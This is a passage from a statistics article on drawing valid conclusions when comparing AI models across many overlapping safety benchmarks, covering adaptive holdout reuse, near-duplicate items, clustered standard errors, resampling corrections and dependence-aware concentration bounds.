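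*A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (De Stefani and Upfal, 2019) proposes a procedure called RadaBound for this situation. It keeps the items hidden and reports only average scores. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, then submits one function at a time, such as the safety score of the latest model version. The user can choose each function based on all the earlier answers and doesn't have to fix the number of submissions in advance.

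RadaBound starts by drawing a fixed set of random sign vectors. For each new function, it calculates how well the scores match each vector and updates that vector's best match so far. The average of these best matches is an estimate of R, which RadaBound uses to calculate an upper bound on the probability that any answer, including the new one, is off by more than ε. If the bound is at most δ(1 − δ), it reports the new function's average score. Otherwise it halts. A version that behaves like its predecessors barely raises the estimate of R, so it uses up little of the allowed error probability.

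De Stefani and Upfal tested RadaBound on synthetic data with 4,000 training points, 4,000 hidden points, 500 features per point and 32 sign vectors. They built a classifier by trying one feature at a time, starting with those most strongly related to the labels in the training data, and kept each feature that improved the score on the hidden points. The labels were pure noise in three of the six settings and were related to 50 of the features in the other three. In all six, RadaBound halted before the reported accuracy left the promised range, and in several it halted close to that point.

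The RadaBound experiments used two error calculations, one valid at any sample size and another that relies on a central limit theorem and allowed more submissions before halting. *Sharper convergence bounds* attributes the slow convergence of RadaBound's error estimates to inequalities that assume the largest possible variance, and derives bounds that adapt to the variance in the data.

The main earlier method, Thresholdout, adds random noise to its answers so that they reveal less about the hidden data points. De Stefani and Upfal calculate that it would need about 3.7 million data points to guarantee ten answers to within 0.05, or 5 percentage points. (They print the tolerance as 0.5, but their arithmetic uses 0.05.) RadaBound needs far fewer, but still more than most safety suites contain. With 200 items, 32 sign vectors and δ = 0.05, the version that is valid at any sample size cannot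 guarantee a tolerance below about 14 percentage points, even if the estimate of R is zero.

RadaBound requires that the hidden items be independent draws from one population and that the user learn about them only through the reported averages. A developer using a public suite can read every item and every failed response, which breaks the second condition. The items may even have been in the model's training data.

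Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee does not cover every way of using the answers. Suppose a user submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random to the 4,000-point test, where the labels are pure noise. The user then reverses every classifier that scored below 50% and submits the majority vote of all 1,000. Each classifier now agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not, and the vote combines these advantages. It scores about 65% on the hidden points and 50% on new ones, an error of about 15 points. With a tolerance of 12 points and δ = 0.1, RadaBound would still report the score, because its estimate of R for 1,001 classifiers is small.

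The calculation counts only the classifiers that the user submitted, but different answers could have led the user to build any of an enormous number of other final classifiers. De Stefani and Upfal's proof accounts for the earlier answers being accurate to within ε, but not for what the user learned from their exact values. The experiments in their paper do not reveal the problem because adding one feature at a time exploits the answers much less efficiently than this vote does.

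The union bound can cover repeated use of a benchmark if the developer receives less information. Suppose an outside evaluator compares each new version with a fixed baseline on the same hidden suite and tells the developer only whether the version passed. The first version is fixed, the second can depend on one pass-or-fail answer, and the third can depend on two. Over ten rounds, a developer with a fixed plan for responding to each answer could submit at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512, or 1,023, different models. A Bonferroni correction for 1,023 comparisons covers all of them, including those the developer never builds. Under the normal approximation, the smallest significant difference in the running example is then 8.6 points, compared with 6.0 points for ten versions fixed in advance.

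## Which independence assumptions fail when benchmarks share items?

The thresholds in the running example depend on two independence assumptions. The first is that the 200 items within a suite are independent, which the normal approximation, the exact sign test and Hoeffding's inequality all require. The second is that the suites are independent of each other. A test based on how many suites a model wins requires this, and so does the Šidák correction, except for two-sided tests on jointly normal averages. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections do not require independent suites.

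Real benchmarks violate independence both between suites and within them. Designers copy items from older benchmarks, and some benchmarks contain many versions of the same request. Copying between suites does little harm to a Bonferroni correction, but repetition within a suite can invalidate the correction's guarantee.

### Items shared between suites

Suppose two suites have n₁ and n₂ items, and k items appear in both. Let the paired differences on distinct items be independent with variance σ², and let the evaluator use the same responses and scores for the shared items in both suites. Each shared item has weight 1/n₁ in one average and 1/n₂ in the other, so the covariance of the two averages is kσ²/(n₁n₂). Dividing by the two standard errors, σ/√n₁ and σ/√n₂, gives

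correlation = k / √(n₁n₂)

Two suites of 200 items with 80 in common have a correlation of 80/200, or 0.4. If a 100-item suite comes entirely from a 400-item one, their correlation is 100/√(100 × 400), or 0.5.

The correlation is lower if the models answer the shared items again for the second suite, because new answers bring new noise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise by sending the same items to the same online models more than once, at the setting meant to minimize randomness. On one benchmark, the typical model's score still changed on 2.8% of items. If A and B both changed that often in the running example, noise would make up about 31% of the variance of the paired differences, and 80 shared items would give a correlation of about 0.28.

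Suppose that all 40 suites contain the same 80 items plus 120 of their own, so that every pair of suites has a correlation of 0.4. If A and B are equally safe, the expected number of false findings is still 40 × 0.00125, or 0.05, because the overlap does not change the chance of a false finding in any one suite. But the family-wise error rate falls from 4.9% to about 3.8%, so the Bonferroni correction is still valid but more conservative.

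The expected number of false findings stays the same while the error rate falls because false findings now tend to occur together. If A happens to do well on the 80 shared items, its score rises in all 40 suites at once. The chance of two or more false findings increases from 0.12% to about 0.7%. A's leads on several overlapping suites are therefore not separate confirmations.

A sign test over suites fails badly because it treats each suite as an independent coin toss. With 40 independent suites and no ties, one of two equally safe models would win 27 or more about 3.8% of the time, so an analyst would call 27 wins significant. With a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of suites, one of the models would win 27 or more about 62% of the time. A correlation of only 0.08 raises the rate to about 24%, because 40 suites form 780 pairs and the small correlations add up.

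The same problem affects the average gap over all suites. Its standard error is 0.34 points if the suites are independent and about 1.4 points if each pair has a correlation of 0.4. This raises the average lead A needs to be called safer from 0.7 to 2.7 points.

### Near-copies within a suite

The Bonferroni guarantee holds only if the actual chance of a false finding in each suite is at most 0.125%, and near-copies of items within a suite can raise that chance far above this limit.

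Suppose a suite's 200 items form 40 independent groups of five near-copies, and the paired differences on the items each have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.8 within a group. If the five differences in a group were independent, their sum would have variance 5σ². The correlation adds 0.8σ² for each of the 20 ordered pairs in the group, so the variance is 21σ², which is 4.2 times as large. The effective number of items is therefore 200/4.2, or about 48, which means the 200 items give only as much precision as 48 independent ones.

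The true standard error is 2.1 × √4.2, or 4.3 points, but an analyst who ignores the groups calculates 2.1 and applies the usual Bonferroni threshold of 6.8 points. That threshold is 1.57 true standard errors instead of the intended 3.23. Two equally safe models will differ by more than 6.8 points in 11.5% of such suites, about 90 times the intended rate. Over 40 independent suites, the analyst should expect four or five false findings, and the chance of at least one is about 99%. A threshold of about 14 points would give the intended error rate.

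A correlation of 0.8 is high, but much weaker dependence also breaks the guarantee:

| Correlation within groups of five | Effective number of items | False findings per suite | Chance of any in 40 suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.125% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 111 | 1.6% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 77 | 4.5% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 48 | 11.5% | 99% |

Adding near-copies to a suite barely improves its precision, even though the calculated standard error shrinks. If a designer doubles the suite to 400 items by turning each group of five into a group of ten, the standard error calculated by assuming independence falls from 2.1 to 1.5 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between items in the same group, the effective number of items rises only from 48 to 49.

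The groups in real benchmarks differ in size. If the group sizes are g₁, g₂ and so on, adding up to n, and ρ is the correlation within groups, the variance of the average grows by the factor

1 + ρ × (Σgⱼ²/n − 1)

Because the formula squares the sizes, one large group can do more damage than many small ones.

Exact tests do not correct for duplicated items. Suppose two models disagree on 20 items, which are four questions repeated five times each, and model A does better on all 20. The sign test treats these as 20 independent coin tosses that all land the same way, and gives a p-value of about 2 in a million. If each model gives the same answer to every copy of a question, there are only four independent tosses, and the correct p-value is 1 in 8.

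Near-copies also invalidate the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. False findings remain extremely rare in the running example because the bound is loose there, with a threshold of 27.2 points that is still more than six true standard errors in the suite with groups of five. In the worst case that the inequality has to cover, the models disagree on every item. If the items were also 40 groups of five exact copies, a gap above 27.2 points would need only 26 of the 40 groups to favor the same model. Equally safe models would produce such a gap about 8% of the time, compared with the stated maximum of 0.125%. The empirical Bernstein bound and the bounds based on Rademacher complexity also assume independent observations, so their proofs fail for the same reason.

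A sign test over suites treats each suite as a single coin toss and requires the suites to be independent. Items shared between suites therefore invalidate the test, but near-copies inside a suite don't, because two equally safe models are still equally likely to win that suite. The Bonferroni-corrected bounds remain valid when suites share items but fail when a suite contains near-copies.

### Overlap in published benchmarks

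Many refusal benchmarks take items from the same earlier datasets. One of the most widely copied is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests generated by a language model. Another is HarmBench, which includes items from an earlier competition. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) lists the source of each of its 100 items, and 45 come from AdvBench, HarmBench or that competition. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark, which takes about a tenth of its items from AdvBench and another tenth from DAN, a database of prompts also generated by a language model.

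For SORRY-Bench, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave nine people a bank of 3,656 items from ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and asked them to select items, edit them or write new ones. They measured the overlap between two items as the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. On average, a SORRY-Bench item had a 44.5% overlap with its closest predecessor. HEx-PHI, another of the ten datasets, was itself partly collected from earlier sources (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026).

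| Benchmark | Items | Where the items come from |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or the earlier competition, 55 new |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | About 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, 10% from DAN, the rest from other earlier work |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 26 identical to earlier items; 75, including those, with over 80% of words in common |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | Red-teaming datasets and earlier benchmarks, then revised |

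These overlaps produce only small correlations between suites. JailbreakBench and AdvBench share 18 items, which gives a correlation of 18/√(100 × 520), or 0.08. The correlation between JailbreakBench and the 296 HarmBench items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used is at most 0.16. Correlations this low hardly affect a Bonferroni correction. They affect a count of wins more, although 40 real suites would not all overlap this much.

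Pooling benchmarks turns the items they share into duplicates. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a pool of about 43,000 prompts from seven public sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. The paper removes near-duplicates by comparing wording, because repeated prompts could give some sources too much weight. This kind of filter catches copied text but can miss requests for the same thing in different words.

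Near-copies within a single benchmark are a more serious problem. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 items ask for the same kind of instructions. If the paired differences on those 24 items had a correlation of 0.8 and all the other items were independent, the variance would rise by a factor of 1.85, reducing the effective number of items from 520 to about 280.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the items in AdvBench are near-identical to other items in the dataset, at a similarity of 0.95. The several safety datasets it examines contain far more duplication than a set of school mathematics problems cut to the same size. The effect on precision depends on how the near-copies are grouped. If 45% of the items came in pairs with a correlation of 0.8, AdvBench would give as much precision as about 380 independent items, but if they came in groups of ten with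 the same correlation, it would give only as much as about 120.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the sizes of groups of questions in their own benchmark in *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities. Of the benchmark's 200 questions about harmful uses of chemistry and biology, 66 come from one source and form 28 groups. Ten of these groups contain near-copies, and the largest three have 12, 9 and 7 questions. Jin and colleagues count 162 distinct questions and conclude that an interval based on 200 is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

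That factor is right if each group counts as one question. In a plain average over all 200 questions, larger groups have more influence, and the formula for unequal groups gives a larger correction. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance rises by a factor of 2.14, so the 200 questions give only as much information as about 93 independent ones, and an interval that assumes independence is too narrow by a factor of 1.46. At the Bonferroni level for 40 suites, the true chance of a false finding would then be about 2.8% instead of 0.125%.

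The near-copies also affect the scores themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no compliant answer to 23.0% of the 200 questions, or 28.4% when each group of near-copies counts as one question. This implies that the model complied with every question in the ten groups, so counting them separately made it look more compliant. The ranking of the twelve models is almost the same either way.

Xie and colleagues deliberately created near-copies of the 440 SORRY-Bench items by rewording, translating or encoding each one in 20 ways, which produced 8,800 new versions. An evaluator who pooled these with the originals would have 9,240 items in groups of 21. They found that the changes can noticeably affect whether a model refuses, so the correlation within groups may be modest, but even at a correlation of 0.2, the 9,240 items would be equivalent to only about 1,850 independent items. If the evaluator instead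 scores each version as a separate suite of 440 items, the near-copies are in different suites, and the Bonferroni correction remains valid when suites are dependent.

### Correlated scores across models

Safety benchmarks can also be related without sharing any items, because they reward similar behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied this in eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 language models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In their version, the probability that a model gives the response a benchmark rewards is

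P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from those below it. After estimating each model's ability on each benchmark, they looked for a smaller number of underlying factors in the 134 models with complete scores.

Three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance between models. Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, so models that refuse more do better on the first two and worse on the third. The number of factors is uncertain, since some statistical criteria favored two. The paper presents only the existence of at least two as firmly established.

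The Bonferroni correction for 40 suites should divide 0.05 by 40, even if the suites measure only three abilities. With 40 independent suites and two equally safe models, testing each suite at 0.05/3 gives a 49% chance of at least one false finding, rather than at most 5%.

The mistake is to confuse two correlations. The 0.89 describes how abilities vary across models, but the family-wise error rate depends on the correlation between sampling errors, which are the differences between the observed and true gaps between A and B that arise from the particular items and answers sampled. Suppose that each of many models has the same true safety rate on two suites, that these rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, and that each measured score has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Scores on the two suites would have a correlation of 0.98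 across models, but the sampling errors for any one pair of models would be uncorrelated.

Of the study's 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were so close in ability that a 40-item test could not distinguish them on any of the benchmarks. The typical pair among these 41 still had different scores on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Many such disagreements cancel out in the average, but those that happen not to cancel can produce a false difference between the models.

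About ten items, chosen for each model according to its earlier answers, were enough to reproduce the ranking of models on HarmBench with a correlation above 0.9. The ranking covers models from very permissive to very strict, and a short test can separate most of those. Detecting a gap of a few points between two similar models takes many more items, so this result does not mean that HarmBench's effective number of items is ten.

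Correlation across models affects what a set of findings means. If A generally refuses more than B, it will probably be truly ahead on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and every similar suite. These findings may all be correct, but together they show one broad difference in behavior. Adding more refusal suites would add wins without showing that A is safer in any other respect. An evaluator who wants to generalize from 40 suites to safety benchmarks at large is treating the suites as a sample. Suites that measure the same ability are not independent for that purpose, and a sign test over them would again overstate the evidence.

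Benchmark labels are a poor guide to which benchmarks rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on one well-known test of social bias was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. Some benchmarks also ranked models more similarly when they shared a format than when they shared a concept.

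Standard item response models also assume that an AI model's results on different items are independent once its ability is known. Near-copies break that assumption and make ability estimates look more precise than they are. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had far fewer test-takers than such methods usually require, so they had to stabilize their estimates with extra assumptions about the items.

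### Curated items and the population they represent

Even a suite with no near-copies may not satisfy Miller's assumption that its items are drawn at random from a larger population. Designers of safety benchmarks select items deliberately rather than sampling them from a defined population. Chao and colleagues chose ten items for each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Xie and colleagues filled 44 categories with ten items each. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the latest models from the major developers refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

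The p-value then refers to an imagined repetition in which the same team, or one like it, builds the suite again by the same process. The usual formula can give a standard error that is too large or too small for such a repetition. It may be too large if the designer always fills the same categories with the same number of items, because this removes some of the variation that random sampling would produce. Having each person write many items has the opposite effect, because one person's items reflect the same habits and interests. The nine contributors to SORRY-Bench supplied about 49 items each. If the paired differences on items from the same contributor had a correlation of just 0.02, the variance of the mean difference would almost double.

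An evaluator can avoid the sampling assumption by making a narrower claim, that A is safer than B on these 200 prompts. Chance then affects only the models' answers. Separate answers to two near-copies can be independent once the prompts are fixed, so near-copies do not invalidate a test of this claim, provided the evaluator estimates the noise from repeated answers to each prompt. A Bonferroni correction over 40 such claims is also valid. But the result does not extend to prompts outside the suites, even rewordings of prompts inside them.

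Even with random sampling, the choice of population would remain open. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test known risks with predetermined prompts or triggers, and only 72 state which risks they leave out. They recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability of unsafe behavior. A family-wise guarantee over 40 suites with predetermined prompts or triggers covers only requests like those the designers thought to include.

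## Which procedures stay valid when benchmarks share items?

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections stay valid when suites share items, so the first step is to fix the p-value of any suite that contains near-copies. The examples below use the earlier suite of 200 items, which form 40 groups of five near-copies, with a correlation of 0.8 between paired differences in the same group.

### Clustered standard errors

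The simplest repair keeps all the items and changes the standard error. Let dᵢ be the paired difference on item i and d̄ the average over the suite. The ordinary formula squares each item's deviation from the average. Miller recommends adding up the deviations within each group first and then squaring the total:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over groups (Σ over items in the group (dᵢ − d̄))²]

The deviations of unrelated items in a group tend to cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the items are copies, the deviations add up and the group counts as one observation. In the example, the standard error rises from 2.1 to 4.3 points and the Bonferroni threshold from 6.8 to about 14. The analyst needs to know which items belong together but not how strongly they are correlated, and the correlation can differ from group to group.

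On real benchmarks, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary one. The 1.88 comes from a set of school mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages, and it implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question. Mandujano Reyes simulated benchmarks with 250 groups of questions and found average ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1. The 1.4 came from groups of 8 to 16 questions with weak dependence, and the 2.1 from groups of 8 to 24 with strong dependence.

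All these ratios describe one model's score. The ratio for a comparison can be lower, because anything that makes a whole group hard for both models cancels in the paired difference. It stays high if a certain kind of request gets past one model's refusals but not the other's. The analyst therefore has to apply the formula to the paired differences. Even a 1.4-fold increase in their standard error would matter. If the threshold stayed at 6.8 points, two equally safe models would differ significantly on 2.1% of suites, and on at least one of 40 independent suites 57% of the time.

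Mandujano Reyes recommends a mixed-effects model, a regression in which each question and each group of questions shifts the scores by a random amount. As specified, this regression misses the dependence that matters for near-copies, because it gives a group the same effect on every AI model, and that effect disappears when one model's score is subtracted from another's. When applied to six real models, with questions grouped by subject, the regression gave a standard error of 1.30 points for the gap between two models, close to the 1.28 from a paired test that ignored the groups. To account for groups that favor one model, the regression would need a further effect for each combination of model and group, while Miller's formula accounts for them without one.

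Mandujano Reyes also checked the Bonferroni correction in the simulation of four equally good models, where it reduced the family-wise error rate over all six pairs from 19.2% to 4.2%. The corrected rate for six independent tests would have been 4.9%, so the correction was only slightly stricter than necessary. A single test of whether any of the four models differs from the others had an error rate of 5.2%, but it does not identify which model differs. The simulation supports using Bonferroni on dependent comparisons, but its questions were not in groups, so it does not cover p-values that near-copies have already distorted.

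Clustered standard errors assume many independent groups. The warning from Bowyer and colleagues about small benchmarks therefore applies to the 40 groups instead of the 200 items. Using a t-distribution with 39 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of groups, partly accounts for this and raises the threshold from 14.0 to 15.1 points.

That allowance is too small when the models differ in only a few groups. Suppose A does better by the same margin in ten of the 40 groups and ties with B in the rest. The p-value is 0.0003 with the normal approximation and 0.0009 with the t-distribution, both below the Bonferroni level of 0.00125. An exact sign test, which treats each of those ten groups as a coin toss, gives 0.0020, which is not significant. The sign test is safer here, but it counts groups instead of items, so if the groups differ in size, the model that wins more groups may not have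 the better average.

Deciding what counts as a group is the hardest part in practice. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, such as the passage that a set of reading questions is based on. Safety suites rarely have such an obvious unit. Groups that are too small leave out some of the dependence and produce false findings, while groups that are too large leave few independent observations. For example, grouping the items in SORRY-Bench by contributor would leave only nine groups.

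An evaluator could also keep one item from each group, chosen by a rule fixed before scoring, and discard the rest. Under the normal approximation, the threshold would be 15.3 points with the 40 remaining items, compared with 14.0 with all 200, so the 160 discarded items added very little information. But two equally safe models would disagree on only about four of the 40 items, too few for a sign test to reach the Bonferroni level.

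### Max-statistic resampling

A Bonferroni correction with clustered standard errors is valid when suites overlap, but it is stricter than necessary. Max-statistic resampling, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed in 1993, measures the overlap and lowers the threshold to match. For 40 suites it works as follows:

1. Pool the distinct items from all the suites, record which suites contain each item, and sort the pool into groups of near-copies. Copies in different suites belong to the same group.
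2. Calculate each suite's gap and its clustered standard error.
3. Draw groups from the pool at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original pool. Each group brings its items into every suite that contains them.
4. In each suite, subtract the original gap from the resampled gap and divide by the resampled standard error. Record the largest of the 40 results, ignoring signs.
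5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold, in standard errors, for all 40 suites.

Subtracting the original gap centers the resampled errors on zero, so they vary roughly as the observed gaps vary around the true ones. A false finding occurs only when the error exceeds the threshold on a suite where the models are equally safe, and the largest of all 40 errors exceeds it only about 5% of the time. Drawing whole groups of items for all suites at once preserves the overlap between suites. If one group appears in 12 suites, all 12 gaps change together in the resamples, as they would with new data.

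How much the threshold falls depends on the correlation between the suites. These figures assume 200 independent items in each suite and the same correlation between every pair of suites:

| Correlation between suites | Shared items, out of 200 | Threshold in standard errors | Threshold in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.22 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 3.14 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 160 | 2.77 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.96 | 4.2 |

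Even when all the suites share 80 items, the threshold falls by only 0.2 points before rounding. Published benchmarks are much less correlated, so the threshold would barely change for them. Resampling helps more when the suites are 40 rewordings of one benchmark or 40 scoring rules applied to the same responses.

In *Max-Rank*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2025) prove that a related method based on ranks follows a similar pattern. It does at least as well as Bonferroni when the tests are independent, and perfectly correlated tests need no correction. They also point out that taking the maximum requires test statistics on comparable scales. A suite with 12 groups produces extreme values more often than one with 200, so it could raise the threshold for every other suite. Westfall and Young's second method avoids this by recording the smallest p-value in each resample instead of the largest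 statistic.

Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a step-down version of max-statistic resampling, and Holm's procedure is the corresponding version of Bonferroni. The analyst removes the suites found significant, recalculates the threshold from the remaining suites, and repeats until no more are significant.

The resampled distribution is an approximation, and it is poor when there are few groups or unsafe responses are rare. Suppose the models differ in only three of a suite's 40 groups. If the analyst draws 40 groups with replacement from that suite, about 4% of the resamples contain none of the three. In those resamples, the standard error is zero and the statistic in step 4 is undefined.

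*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduced the software package evalstats in September 2026, compared eleven ways of correcting p-values, counting no correction as one. The simulations covered 3 to 20 models tested in pairs on the same 15 to 1,000 items. Power was the share of simulations in which the best model differed significantly from every other model. For scores of 0 or 1, the averages were:

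| Correction | Family-wise error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |

Resampling therefore brought the error rate closer to the permitted 5% but detected very little more. The Westfall–Young error rate reached 6.9% with 50 items. On real benchmark data, the Romano–Wolf rate was 7.8% with ten items. The paper recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 items or more, and Shaffer's procedure for smaller samples or when any model's rarer outcome occurs fewer than five times. Many safety suites would therefore need Shaffer's procedure, because a strong model may give fewer than five unsafe responses.

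Confidence intervals based on the maximum did much worse. When the models really differed and scores were 0 or 1, all the intervals contained their true differences in 86% of simulations on average, instead of 95%, and in only 3% in the worst case. The cause is very lopsided data, such as a suite on which one model almost never fails and the other sometimes does.

These results apply only partly to 40 suites. The comparison did not vary the dependence between items, so it did not test resampling whole groups. Shaffer's procedure also loses its advantage, because it relies on logical links between pairs of models. For example, if A and C are both as good as B, they must be equally good. Suites have no such links, since two models can be equally safe on any combination of them, so the procedure reduces to Holm's.

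### Bounds for dependent items

Concentration bounds can also allow for near-copies. The best known of these bounds is an inequality Svante Janson published in 2004. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) uses it as a starting point for a range of other bounds. To apply it, the evaluator draws a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items that may be dependent. Sets of items with no line between them must be independent.

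The evaluator then colors the points so that no line joins two of the same color. Items of one color are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each color separately, and the proof combines the colors into one bound. Let χ be the number of colors needed. (The exact theorem uses the fractional chromatic number, which can be slightly smaller.) For paired differences, which lie between −1 and +1, the inequality becomes

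P(|observed gap − true gap| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−nt² / (2χ))

This is Hoeffding's inequality with n/χ items in place of n. Groups of five near-copies need five colors, so 200 items count as 40. At the Bonferroni level for 40 suites, the threshold rises from 27.2 points to 60.7. A model can't lead by that much over one that responds safely to 90% of the items, because the largest possible lead is 10 points.

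Janson's inequality requires knowing only which observations are dependent. Zhang and Amini regard this as an advantage because it is often much easier to judge whether two observations are related than to measure how strongly. The inequality also suits chains of similar items. If each of 200 items resembles only the next one in the chain, two colors are enough and the effective sample size is 100. An analyst using clustered standard errors would have to put the whole chain in one group.

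The drawback is that the largest group sets the number of colors for the whole suite. Because AdvBench has 24 similar items, its 520 items would count as about 22 under Janson's inequality, even if the other 496 were independent. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) improves the bound when only some observations have copies. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to group totals gives the same improvement. The effective number of items is then n²/Σgⱼ², where gⱼ is the size of group j, which would be about 252 for AdvBench.

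Using the variance helps more than refining the graph. *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) notes that Janson also proved Bernstein-type inequalities, which are tighter when the variance is small. For separate groups, an evaluator can apply the ordinary Bernstein inequality to the 40 group averages, which gives a threshold of about 23 points if their variance is known.

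| Method for the suite with near-copies | Threshold | Main assumption besides independent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error, normal approximation | 14.0 points | Many groups |
| Clustered standard error, t-distribution | 15.1 points | Group averages close to normal |
| Bernstein on group averages | 23 points | Known variance |
| Janson | 61 points | Scores with fixed limits |

Cross-validation presents a harder version of the same problem. With five or ten folds, any two of the classifiers share most of their training data, so their errors are related. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, extends the Cross Upper-Bound Validation method to allow for this. The extension concerns the gap between a fold's true error rate and its observed one. If the gaps for K folds have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent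 folds:

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Five folds with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent folds. The paper's abstract has K² in the numerator, which must be a mistake, because five independent folds would then count as 25. The same formula, applied to each group of five near-copies, gives an effective number of about 48 items for the example suite.

The analyst needs a value for ρ to use this bound, but Gorriz acknowledges that it cannot be obtained from the cross-validation scores alone. Each gap includes a true error rate that nobody observes, and the correlation between observed accuracies in different folds is not a substitute. The value has to come from another source, such as a separate set of data not used in training. Gorriz also tested a version that estimates the dependence and adds a margin for error in the estimate. In simulations with 50 to 5,000 observations,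 its upper limit on the error rate was always 100%, which is uninformative because no classifier can exceed it.

A second bound in the paper avoids ρ by using Hölder's inequality, which limits the expected value of a product even when its factors are dependent. This bound allows for the possibility that all K folds are copies of one another, so the penalty for their average is as large as for a single fold. With 50 observations and a true error rate of about 23%, it put the upper limit at 60.9% on average, compared with 39.5% for a Hoeffding bound that ignored the dependence. With 5,000 observations, the limits were 26.1% and 23.9%. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) gives a new proof of Janson's result using a related inequality. For five near-copies in each group, the Hölder approach gives the same 61 points.

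With item-level benchmark data, the evaluator sees every paired difference and has 40 independent groups in each suite. The evaluator can therefore estimate the average's precision from the variation between group totals, without knowing the true gap or the correlation within groups. Cross-validation provides no such independent groups because the classifiers share training data. Each of Gorriz's two bounds also covers only one average at a time, so an evaluator with 40 suites would still have to divide δ by 40.

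### Holding the items fixed

If the claim covers only the prompts in hand, the randomness of the models' answers is the only source of chance. The evaluator can make the answers independent, even for near-copies, by starting a new conversation for each one, with no stored responses and no shared memory. If the evaluator collects K answers from each model on each item, the standard error of the gap is

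SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (s²_A,i + s²_B,i) / K]

where s²_A,i and s²_B,i are the variances of the two models' answers on item i. Estimating them takes at least two answers per item, and many more if unsafe answers are rare.

The difference in cost is large. In the suite with near-copies, suppose that all five items in a group have the same true difference between the models, and that random answers account for the remaining 20% of the variance. The Bonferroni threshold for the claim about these 200 prompts is then 3.1 points with one answer per item from each model, if the answer variances are known, and 1.0 point with ten. For the claim about all prompts of this kind, ten answers per item lower the threshold only from 14.0 to 13.7 points. (Where the randomness of answers is the larger part of the variance, as Wang usually found, the correlation between single answers to near-copies would be below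 0.5, and near-copies would do less damage than in this example.)

Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, is a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller warns that it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly varies across questions and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

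In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) apply the same approach to agents trained by reinforcement learning. They hold the task fixed, train each agent several times from different random starting points, and treat only the scores as random. They run the agents in small batches, often five runs each, and check after each batch whether the evidence is sufficient. Their test compares the observed difference with differences obtained by shuffling the scores between agents, and controls the family-wise error rate over all pairs.

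For small samples, the guarantee covers only the null hypothesis that two agents have identical distributions of scores. Agents with the same average can still differ in how much their scores vary. The same limit applies when an evaluator shuffles answers between A and B on fixed prompts, since two models can be equally safe overall but fail on different prompts.

Mathieu and colleagues leave comparisons across many tasks for later work. They know of no proper guarantee for claims like "one agent beats another on more than 20 of 26 games." The partial conjunction test can support such a claim if each game has a valid p-value and the evaluator chose the threshold number of games in advance.

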